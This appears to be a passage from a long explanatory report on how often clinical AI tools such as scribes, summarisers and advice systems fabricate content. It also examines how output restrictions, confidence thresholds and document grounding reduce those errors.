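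Some of the improvements are uncertain. Major hallucinations fell from four to one in a set of 25 notes, which could easily be chance, though the fall in omissions is harder to attribute to chance. The team also kept adjusting its prompts on the same small set of consultations, so they may do worse on new patients.

Asgari and colleagues say their best configurations made fewer errors than doctors do, but they compare their own major errors with an earlier study's count of about one error and four omissions, of any severity, per human-written note. When minor omissions are included, the model left out 3.4 items per note with their best free-text prompt, not much better than four. In their own experiment, the notes written by clinicians contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

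### From sentences to notes

A rate of 1.47% sounds low, but a doctor signs a whole note. If each sentence independently has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance that a 30-sentence note contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. For major hallucinations, the rate per sentence is 84/12,999, or 0.65%, and the same calculation gives about 18%.

Hallucinations are probably not independent, because a confusing consultation or a bad prompt can cause several at once. A 30-sentence note contains 0.44 of them on average, however they are distributed. If no note had more than one, 44% of notes would have a hallucination. If they always occurred three to a note, only about 15% would. The concentration of hallucinations in a single configuration suggests some clustering, so the 36% estimate, which assumes independence, is more likely to be too high than too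 low.

This conversion makes some seemingly contradictory results agree. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports that 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco contained a hallucination. That is almost thirty times 1.47%, but it would correspond to about 1.8% per sentence if the summaries were about 30 sentences long.

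In that study, only 33% of GPT-4's summaries were free of any errors, compared with 10% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Most of the errors were fairly harmless. The average score for potential harm was 0.57 out of 7, and only three errors scored 4 (possible permanent harm) or higher.

Studies also define hallucinations differently. Kornblith reports inaccuracies, found in 10% of GPT-4's summaries, separately from hallucinations, whereas Asgari and colleagues counted a sentence that contradicted the transcript as a hallucination. Inferences are harder to classify. For example, a patient might mention her blue inhaler and the note might say that she has asthma, although nobody said so. Abridge, a company that sells note-writing software, grades such claims on a scale that runs from directly supported, through reasonable and questionable inferences, to unmentioned and contradicted. A company could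 report a considerably lower hallucination rate by counting questionable inferences as supported. *Beyond human ears*, a review of the risks of such software, puts the lower published rates at around 1% to 3% and notes that they depend on how broadly researchers define a hallucination.

### Summaries inside the hospital record

Hospital charts are longer and messier than mock consultations. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues about a tool that Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, builds into its system. The tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 encounters in a group of seven hospitals.

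The headline is misleading because the 12% is the share of claims that were flagged, not a share of summaries or of time. The researchers built an AI detector that split each summary into small factual claims and checked them separately. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims in 671 summaries, or about seven of the roughly 60 claims in an average summary. Summaries with no flags must therefore have been rare, unless the flags were heavily clustered.

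The detector's accuracy is the weak point. The researchers developed it on 30 summaries and compared it with physicians' judgements on only five more, which contained 295 claims. It agreed with the physicians on 96.95% of the claims and disagreed on nine. Assuming the same error rate elsewhere, the true hallucination rate would be nearer 9% if all nine were false alarms and nearer 15% if all nine were missed hallucinations. Five summaries are also too few to show how the detector handles unusual patients.

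On average, the tool drew on only 5.8% of the notes available for a patient. Hospital notes repeat one another a good deal, so it didn't necessarily miss 94% of the information, but a drug allergy recorded only in an unread note could appear in the summary only by chance. Such gaps can arise from limits on what a tool reads. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier Epic tool at UC San Diego that considered only certain kinds of notes and could handle 8,192 tokens, including its own output, a limit that the notes from a long admission easily exceed.

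The output was also unstable. When users regenerated a summary, the new version had the same meaning as the old one in only 37.9% of 385 pairs, so even a careful check of one version is little evidence that the next is accurate.

Physicians in a Stanford pilot reported far fewer fabrications. For ten weeks, 11 hospital physicians used a tool based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft summaries of hospital stays, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that they used its text in 57% of 384 discharges and gave detailed feedback on 100 summaries. They reported omissions in 25% of these, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, and saw no potential for harm in 88%. Stanford used the tool routinely for six months after the pilot, then replaced it with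 a similar one from the hospital's record supplier (Stanford University, 2026).

This 2% and Kornblith's 42% are both shares of summaries, so the denominator can't explain the gap. A newer model probably explains part of it. The judges may too, since a physician trying to discharge a patient will notice fewer mistakes than a reviewer looking for them. Where the studies draw the line between inaccuracy and hallucination also matters. Adding the two categories gives at most 22% for the Stanford tool and at most 52% for GPT-4, which is still a large difference but far less than twentyfold.

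### Scribes in the consulting room

An AI scribe records a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note. It can make mistakes when transcribing the speech or when writing it up. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a paper by cardiologists in the Netherlands, reports that their scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. A reader will spot those errors. Another draft advised the patient to continue chemotherapy when the patient had only described earlier cancer treatment, which is harder to spot because a doctor might have written it.

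The best-known audit comes from Ontario, which had approved 20 AI scribes for doctors to buy. According to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), testers ran two simulated consultations through each scribe. The province's auditor general published the results in May 2026. All 20 had some problem. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, more than half recorded wrong medical information, such as the wrong drug, and 45% fabricated content.

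That 45% is a share of vendors, not of notes. Nine vendors fabricated something in at least one of their two tests, so between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes contained a fabrication. If all the scribes were equally likely to fabricate, the chance p for a single note would satisfy 1 − (1 − p)² = 0.45, which makes p about 26%. That is somewhat lower than the 36% estimated from the GPT-4 notes, but two conversations are a very small sample and the vendors' notes may have been shorter.

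People disagree about how old these results are. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that Will Falk, a consultant, dismissed the tests as several years old and overtaken by better systems. The C.D. Howe Institute, drawing on a discussion among experts, says the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025. Either way, the results don't describe the scribes on sale in December 2026.

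Evidence from real clinics comes mostly from the doctors who use the scribes. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with a scribe in two months of 2024 but rated only 356 of them, or 4.7%. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that hallucinations were infrequent, based on doctors' own checks of random notes. A doctor who checks a note after a day of appointments is relying on memory, so these checks probably miss false details that sound plausible. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, 64% of health professionals surveyed said they had encountered a clinically relevant error in an AI-drafted document, but someone who reads hundreds of drafts is likely to see one even if errors are rare.

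Omissions are usually the most common error in these notes. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found them in all six products it compared. Incorrect entries can outnumber omissions when the software has to fill in specific items. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that uses video as well as audio, and had it record simulated patients' medicines. Of 2,160 items, it entered 36 incorrectly and omitted 10. One incorrect entry recorded no known allergies for a patient who was allergic to prawns.

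A scribe can also repeat someone else's mistake, like the summary that copies a wrong allergy from the chart. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of them in the note and the other 12. Ten of the mistakes were in translating the patient's words, and the scribes repeated 8 and 10 of those, respectively.

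The main rates differ in almost every respect:

| Source | Text and system | Who judged | What the rate counts | Rate of fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Notes on mock consultations, GPT-4 | Two doctors per note | Sentences | 1.47% |
| Kornblith | Emergency summaries, GPT-4 | Study reviewers | Summaries | 42% |
| Yesil Science | Hospital summaries, Epic tool | AI detector | Factual claims | 11.79% |
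| epocrates | Hospital summaries, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Physicians using the tool | Summaries | 2% |
| C.D. Howe Institute | Two mock consultations, 20 scribes | Health ministry and agency staff | Vendors | 45% |

### When the output is advice

Doctors also ask AI systems what to do next. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for this kind of advice, built from questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The latest version of the benchmark, from 2026, has 100 cases in ten specialties, plus 1,000 variants with changes that should not affect the advice.

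The team listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take in each case, 4,249 in all. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action on a nine-point scale, according to whether its benefits outweighed its harms and how badly the patient could suffer from a wrong choice. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed. Software based on language models then matched each system's advice to the list, and agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another.

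Twenty language models and four specialised medical search tools gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test.

The remainder were errors of commission, meaning inappropriate recommendations, which are not necessarily fabrications. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested cautiously trying the drug again, whereas GPT-5.5 gave a stronger answer, recommending that the next dose be withheld and that she be referred urgently to an allergist. Gemini's advice was dangerous, but it was an error of judgement that did not require an invented fact. Conversely, if a system invented a normal test result and therefore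 failed to order the test, the benchmark would record an omission. Because the benchmark grades actions, it can't measure how often systems fabricate.

The omission figure may also be somewhat too high. Wu and colleagues note that the grading software often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it. They also note that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, and a doctor may not need a reminder to arrange another appointment.

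### Compared with doctors' own writing

To judge whether switching to AI makes records better or worse, we need to know the error rate of human-written notes for the same patients as well as the AI's. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), researchers in San Francisco compared the two for 100 hospital stays of three to six days. Reviewers rated them similar in overall quality. The AI summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies, but the physicians' summaries were just as likely to contain hallucination-type errors. Average potential for harm was low for both, at 0.84 out of 7 for the AI and 0.36 for the physicians.

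Some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may have been true. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* quotes a passage in which the researchers suggest that a physician may have learned something about the patient that nobody had written down. A language model has no such private knowledge, so the unsupported details it adds are more likely to be wrong. Models could therefore make more false statements than physicians even if both make unsupported statements at the same rate.

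*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. Reviewers found no significant difference in correctness, but both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI's version in 85.3%.

A third comparison was less favourable to the software. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested an Epic tool on 100 admissions at NYU Langone. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of the physician-written ones, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. Light editing is therefore poor evidence that a draft was accurate.

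### From errors to harm

None of these studies measured how many patients were harmed. Their severity scores describe what could happen if nobody corrected an error and someone acted on it. When reporters asked about the Ontario audit, the minister responsible stressed that the errors had turned up in testing and that doctors make the final decisions (CP24, 2026). That is a fair point about the audit, but it doesn't show that doctors catch such errors in practice.

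Estimating actual harm requires knowing how often reviewers miss a fabrication, how often it then changes a patient's treatment, and how often that change harms the patient. The last two are particularly hard to trace. If a summary wrongly lists metformin and the patient becomes ill a month later, her new doctor may have no reason to suspect the summary.

Reporting systems have only begun to collect such cases. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Voluntary reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors go unreported or how many AI-written notes the reporting hospitals produce.

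## What does restricting a system's outputs achieve?

A hospital that buys a language model usually can't retrain it, but it can limit what the system outputs. It can add an instruction to the prompt, such as "mention only drugs in the chart". An instruction changes the probabilities of the next tokens without ruling any of them out, so a drug outside the chart can still appear. Alternatively, the software around the model can block everything outside a permitted set, even if the model gives it a high probability.

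### Asking the model to be careful

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested how adding a caution to the prompt affects a model's answers. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes how they wrote 300 fictional patient cases, each with one made-up disease, symptom or test. They gave every case to six models under three conditions, for 5,400 answers in total. One condition used the default settings, another added a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate, and the third lowered the temperature. An answer counted as a hallucination if it treated the invented detail as real, and passed if it expressed doubt or left the detail out.

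With default settings, the six models accepted the made-up disease in about half to 82.7% of cases, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). The caution lowered the average from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o, the best model, went from 53% to 23%, while the worst, a distilled version of DeepSeek, started above 80%. Lowering the temperature made no real difference, which would make sense if the most likely continuation already treats the disease as real.

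The same group repeated the test on a newer model in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 accepted the invention in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o. Adding one cautionary instruction reduced this to 7.67%, but that is still about one run in thirteen. Both models are old by now, and current ones may respond differently.

These rates apply to cases with a planted false detail, and few real charts mention a disease that doesn't exist. Because every case contains a false detail, the test also can't show whether the caution makes a model doubt true details. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a similar test for laboratory data that pairs each altered record with a correct version to detect unfounded criticism as well.

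### Blocking disallowed tokens

Constrained decoding enforces a limit while the model generates text. Before each token, the software compares the text so far with the permitted outputs and works out which tokens could still lead to one of them. It sets the raw score of every other token to minus infinity, which turns that token's probability into zero. Then it scales up the probabilities of the tokens that remain. If A is the set of allowed tokens, a token i in A gets the probability

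p′ᵢ = pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ, with the sum taken over the tokens j in A

The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the output is complete. The model's parameters do not change.

A developer can restrict outputs to a closed list, such as the drugs that a hospital stocks, or to anything that fits a fixed form. A prescription form might require a drug from the list, then a number, a unit and either "once daily" or "twice daily". The software tracks which field is being filled in and allows only the tokens that fit it. This guarantees that the dose field contains a number, but the form accepts both 500 mg and 5,000 mg unless the developer also sets a range for each drug.

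### A drug field with three entries

Suppose the woman who never took metformin has three drugs on her medication list: lisinopril and metoprolol for blood pressure, and atorvastatin for cholesterol. Her doctors stopped the metoprolol during her stay because it slowed her heart too much, but nobody has updated the list. The discharge form has a field for a drug she should keep taking, and it accepts only those three names.

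Drug names often consist of several tokens. Suppose the model gives "met" a probability of 0.50 as the first token, "lis" 0.20 and "ator" 0.10, with the other 0.20 spread over tokens that don't begin any of the three names. After "met", it gives "formin" 0.90 and "oprolol" 0.10. Without restrictions, metformin is the most likely output, at 0.50 × 0.90, or 45%.

The restriction still allows "met" as the first token because metoprolol starts with it. Rescaling raises its probability from 50% to 62.5% (0.50/0.80). The software then blocks "formin", so "oprolol" is the only possible continuation. The field therefore contains metoprolol 62.5% of the time, although the model gave that drug a probability of only 5%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the probability of metformin, which also starts with "met".

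For a short list, the software can avoid this distortion by calculating the probability of each whole name and scaling those up instead.

| Drug | No restriction | Blocking token by token | Comparing whole names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin (never taken) | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Metoprolol (stopped) | 5% | 62.5% | 14% |
| Lisinopril (correct) | 20% | 25% | 57% |
| Atorvastatin (correct) | 10% | 12.5% | 29% |
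| Anything else | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Either method stops the system from outputting metformin, but neither stops it from wrongly choosing metoprolol. That error may be harder to catch. A pharmacist who compares the form with the medication list would notice metformin at once, but might miss metoprolol because it is on the list. A restriction can also block a correct answer when its list is incomplete. If a doctor started a new drug this morning and hasn't recorded it, the system can't output that drug.

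### When no entry is right

Now suppose another field on the form asks for the woman's diabetes drug and accepts the same three names. She has no diabetes drug, but the software has to fill in something, so it will name a heart drug or a cholesterol drug. The restriction causes this error, because a free-text model could have written "none".

Adding "none of these" to the list makes the right answer possible, but the model still has to choose it. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models were each given 200 made-up names of bacterial species and told to answer "NA" if they did not know the species. In 33.6% of the answers, the models assigned the nonexistent species to a category anyway. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5 nano and 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. A hospital would therefore need to test its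 system on cases where "none of these" is correct, because the problem would not show up if every patient in the test set took one of the listed drugs.

### Copying instead of writing

An extractive system lets the model choose passages but not write them. For example, software can number the sentences in a patient's chart and block every output except those numbers. A separate program then copies the chosen sentences into the summary word for word. The summary can't include a statement that the patient takes metformin unless somebody wrote it in the chart.

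Sentences copied accurately from a chart can still mislead. Suppose a nurse wrote, "Her husband is also unwell. Takes metformin for diabetes." If the system copies only the second sentence, the summary implies that the patient takes metformin. "Continue metoprolol" may have been right at admission and wrong by discharge. An extractive system also repeats any mistake in the chart, and it may leave out the one sentence that matters. It also can't combine ten scattered notes into one clear account of the stay, which is much of the reason for using a generative model.

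### Billing codes as a test

Hospitals translate diagnoses and procedures into billing codes to get paid. These codes are well suited to testing closed lists because an official catalogue contains every valid code, so anyone can check whether a given code exists.

*AI integration in nephrology* summarises a benchmark in which four language models had to supply medical codes from their descriptions. GPT-4 did best, with exact matches for 45.9% of codes in ICD-9-CM (an older American list of diagnoses), 33.9% in ICD-10-CM (its more detailed successor) and 49.8% in CPT (a list of procedures). Llama 2 70B scored below 3% on all three. Many wrong answers were codes for something similar, but some were codes that do not exist. The models did better on frequently used codes, as one would expect if rare codes seldom appear in training text. The nephrology researchers' own test covered only codes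 for kidney disease and found 99% accuracy for ChatGPT 4.0, so results depend heavily on which codes are tested.

Restricting the system to valid codes would stop it from inventing codes. We can estimate how much that would help from an experiment by Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026), *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*. They gave GPT-5 the surgeons' reports of 100 operations on meningiomas, tumours of the membranes around the brain, and asked for the German procedure codes. They counted two kinds of hallucination: codes that don't exist and real codes that don't match the operation. They also varied which documents the model received with each report.

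| Documents supplied | Reports coded correctly, of 100 | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 105 |
| Official catalogue of codes | 44 | 51 |
| Sample phrases with their codes | 70 | 2 |
| Rules for choosing codes | 79 | 8 |
| All of these | 86 | 6 |

Attaching the catalogue halved the hallucinations but didn't raise the number of correctly coded reports. The 662-page catalogue lists the valid codes but, as Lehmann and colleagues point out, doesn't explain how to interpret them. Rules and examples explained this and helped far more. The catalogue was also only an attachment, so the model could still produce codes that weren't in it.

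The five versions averaged 18.8 nonexistent codes and 15.6 misused ones per 100 reports, so blocking nonexistent codes would have ruled out about 55% of the hallucinations. But the nonexistent codes were concentrated in a few reports. On average, 6.2% of reports contained one, while 13% contained a misused code. Software that must output a valid code might also have replaced a nonexistent code with a wrong one that exists, as happened with metoprolol. That could be worse, because coders can easily spot a code that isn't in the catalogue but are likely to miss a misused one.

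In an earlier study by the same group, *Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports*, the models' most common error was to add the billing code for cranioplasty, a repair of the skull. This apparently happened because the surgeon had described in detail how he put back the piece of bone removed at the start of the operation. The code is valid, so restricting the models to a list of valid codes would not have prevented the error.

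A shorter list can make the choice easier. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, a search program picked candidates from 73,563 labelled concepts, and the model had to choose the best code for a clinical phrase from those candidates. Of the 33 models tested on 437 phrases in Brazilian Portuguese, 28 scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, and most models returned valid codes. The models were again only asked, not forced, to keep to the list, and those with fewer than 3 billion parameters had trouble with the required format, which constrained decoding would have enforced. Improving the search raised scores by up to 4 points, presumably because a model can't choose the right code if the search has left it out.

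### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Since October 5, 2026, adults in Utah have been able to get a new acne prescription from an AI system without seeing a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health, the company behind the system, charges from $4.99 a month. Patients upload photographs of their face and answer questions about their health. The system then selects one of a set of preapproved treatments and, according to the company, can't write an open-ended prescription. All of the treatments are applied to the skin, and the system doesn't cover severe acne (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the fullest account). Company clinicians handle any case that needs another kind of drug.

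A system that can only choose from a list of acne treatments is in effect a predictive model, so it can't invent a drug or prescribe an opioid. It could still choose an unsuitable cream or treat a rash that isn't acne, but physicians can count such errors for each treatment on the list.

Physicians check less as the pilot grows. They approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, of 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them daily afterwards. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as roughly the next 500 patients, which would put the switch to weekly samples at about the 600th patient rather than the 500th.

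Nolla Health says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If that holds in the pilot, they would disagree with up to 4 prescriptions in the first stage and up to 20 in the second, when the patient may already have the cream. Some of those disagreements would be differences of opinion, not errors. The first stage is also too small to reveal rare faults. If the system made a serious mistake for one patient in 200, there would be about a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) that none of the first 100 patients would be affected.

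The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also limits the arrangement to twelve months and forbids the company to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the system's outputs. It also states that it is not an endorsement. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and questioned whether the system needs clearance as a medical device.

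An earlier Utah pilot is even more like the drug field with three entries. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* lets an AI system renew a patient's existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system can't start anyone on metformin, but it could renew a drug that the patient should stop taking.

### Setting a threshold for declining

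A deployer can also make a system decline to answer when confidence is low, even if the model did not learn to do this in training. The surrounding software gives each answer a confidence score. It shows the answer if the score reaches a threshold, λ, and otherwise shows "I don't know".

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) computes the score by asking the model the same question several times and having it rate how similar its answers are. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday would score low, so the software would decline to answer. The score would be high, however, if a model gave the same wrong date every time.

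The harder problem is where to put the threshold. Conformal methods choose it from past cases so that the error rate stays below a limit, α, that the deployer has picked. The deployer collects n calibration cases with known answers and counts, for each possible threshold, the number k of cases in which the system would have shown a wrong answer. It then uses the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

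Suppose that a hospital has 199 calibration cases, wants an error rate of at most 5% and compares four thresholds:

| Threshold | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | (k + 1) / 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 40 | 20.5% |
| 0.5 | 160 | 21 | 11% |
| 0.7 | 120 | 9 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 60 | 2 | 1.5% |

The hospital should choose 0.7, for much the same reason as in the butterfly example. If the next patient's case is similar to the 199 old ones, each of the 200 cases is equally likely to be the new one. At this threshold, nine of the old cases lead to a wrong answer on the screen, and the new one might too, which makes at most 10 of the 200. So the chance of a wrong answer on the screen for the next patient is at most 10/200, or 5%.

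To meet this guarantee, the system declines 79 of the 199 questions, or about 40%. The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines, so a hospital would be misreading the guarantee if it told its doctors that at most 5% of answers are wrong. Of the 120 answers doctors would see, 9 are wrong, or 7.5%.

In experiments, the method in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* kept hallucinations within the chosen limit on several sets of questions. On questions with long answers, it declined to answer considerably less often than methods that use the model's token probabilities as the score. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, the two approaches did about equally well.

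The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) states this condition as a requirement that the calibration examples come from the true distribution of the data. If the hospital calibrates the system on adults and then uses it on the children's ward, the 5% guarantee no longer holds. It also fails if the supplier replaces the model with a newer version, because the old scores came from a different system. The software will not signal either failure, so the hospital has to collect new cases and calibrate again after such changes.

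Even when the condition holds, the limit applies only to the average. If 90% of questions concern common drugs and 1% of those get a wrong answer, the error rate for rare drugs could be 41% and the overall rate would still be 5%. The limit also counts a trivial error the same as a dangerous one. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, make the same objection to hallucination rates in general, because a clinician who relies on a made-up treatment protocol will act quite differently from one who relies on a made-up citation. A deployer could partly answer both objections by calibrating separately for rare drugs or for dangerous errors, but that requires enough past cases of each. With a limit of 1%, the formula requires at least 99 cases, even if the system made no errors.

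### The text around the fields

A discharge summary needs free text because the family doctor has to know why the hospital stopped metoprolol and what to do if the woman's blood pressure rises, and no closed list covers that. But if the form has a comments box, the model can falsely write there that she started metformin for newly diagnosed diabetes, even though the drug field would have blocked the word. Removing the box prevents this error but also removes the explanation. A confidence threshold is a poor fit too, because rejecting a whole summary over one doubtful sentence would discard a lot of accurate text.

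Some systems partly restrict free text. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside monitor in which a language model explains a patient's readings in exactly three sentences. The software sends drafts in the wrong form to a fallback and rejects any draft containing a number it can't trace to the data in the prompt, such as an invented pulse of 140. But the filter, as the paper puts it, "bounds fabrication but not misinterpretation". The number check would pass a sentence that correctly quotes a pulse of 118 but wrongly calls it an improvement, or one that invents a symptom without giving a number.

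## What does grounding in documents or patient records achieve?

A developer can also ground the free text in a discharge summary, which means giving the model documents at the time of use, such as the patient's chart or a treatment guideline, and requiring it to base its output on them. Grounding can supply facts that the training data lacks, such as the drugs a patient received this morning or a guideline published after the model's training ended.

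A short patient chart fits into the prompt whole, but a medical library is too large, so software first has to search it and pass only the relevant parts to the model. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and some companies have advertised it to lawyers as a way to avoid hallucinations altogether.

### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a doctor asks, "Can I start metformin in a patient with an eGFR of 38?" The eGFR estimates how well the kidneys filter blood, and lower values are worse. In this example, an older guideline set the limit at 30, but the current one advises against starting metformin below 45, so the right answer is no.

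Some of the work happens before anyone asks a question. In the most common setup, which *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* outlines, software splits the documents into passages called chunks. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. When the question arrives, it goes through the same model. The software compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector d, often by their cosine similarity:

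sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides by the lengths of the two vectors. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, none with a clear meaning, so this simplified example uses only two, one for diabetes drugs and one for kidneys. The doctor's question has the vector (0.8, 0.6).

| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
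|---|---|---|
| Older guideline on metformin and the kidneys | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 |
| Current guideline on metformin and the kidneys | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Study of metformin and weight loss | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Advice on diet in kidney disease | (0, 1) | 0.60 |

The software puts the highest-scoring passages into the prompt, along with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. Like a caution in the prompt, the passages make some tokens more likely when the model writes its answer, but they don't rule any out.

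*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* compares three ways of citing hospital notes when answering patients' questions about their hospital stay. The model can cite sentences from the notes as it writes, add citations after it has finished, or receive a chosen set of sentences and answer only from those. Adding citations afterwards seems the riskiest, because the model may have written something that no sentence in the notes supports and then has to cite one anyway.

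### Where the answer can go wrong

The search may not find the right passage. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with a typical medical system. The study used 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of a medical licensing exam, and listed 1,924 facts that adequate answers would need. Medical experts then read the 16 top-ranked passages for each question. Only 21.8% of the passages contained any of the necessary facts, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 did. Together, the retrieved passages covered 40.7% of the necessary facts.

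A search for passages that resemble the question can miss useful ones. A description of a sick child, for example, may share few words with the passage that distinguishes the two most likely diagnoses. The search can also return passages that resemble the question but are irrelevant. When someone asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and one of the models used them in its answer.

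An outdated passage can outrank the current one, as in the metformin example, because the similarity score doesn't reflect which guideline is in force. Similarly, when a user asked about abortion regulations, the legal research tool Lexis+ AI applied a standard that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, and cited a case that was still valid but described the old rule. Supplying the newer evidence may not be enough either. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested whether models would revise an old recommendation when the prompt also contained the evidence from the updated guideline, and found systematic failures.

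Splitting a document can change what a passage appears to mean. Suppose the current guideline has a heading, "Patients already taking metformin", followed by advice to continue at a reduced dose if the eGFR is between 30 and 44. If the split falls just after the heading, the second chunk seems to permit metformin at an eGFR of 38, even for patients not already taking it.

Even with the right passage in the prompt, the model may misread it or add to it. For example, GPT-4o told a user that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen, but the study it cited had only used that dose and had not examined which dose was safest. A model may also cite something that the search never returned. In the experiment by Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of those from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, were not in the search results. A manual check of a sample of these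 could not confirm that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed. If the sample was typical, about 1.5% of all GPT-4o's references and 27% of Llama's were untraceable, although both models had real passages to cite.

### Supported is not the same as true

When an answer cites a document, a person can check it by comparing it with the cited passage, instead of having to find out whether it is true, which may require searching the literature. The comparison usually requires reading only a few sentences, and someone who knows little about metformin can do much of it. Kalai and Vempala exempted summaries from their bound for the same reason.

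But a claim can be supported and false, or true and unsupported:

| | The cited passage supports it | The cited passage doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Do not start", citing the current guideline | "Do not start", citing the weight-loss study |
| False | "You can start", citing the older guideline | "You can start", citing the current guideline |

A check that only tests whether the cited source supports the answer would pass the dangerous answer taken from the older guideline and reject the correct answer with the wrong citation. Similarly, a link to the patient's chart will make an allergy recorded by mistake look verified.

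Companies can therefore make very different claims about the same system. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) counts an answer as a hallucination if it is false or cites a source that doesn't support it, which covers every cell of the table but the first. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations for Lexis+ AI, which was accurate at most in the sense that the links led to real documents. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it offered a real opinion by another judge.

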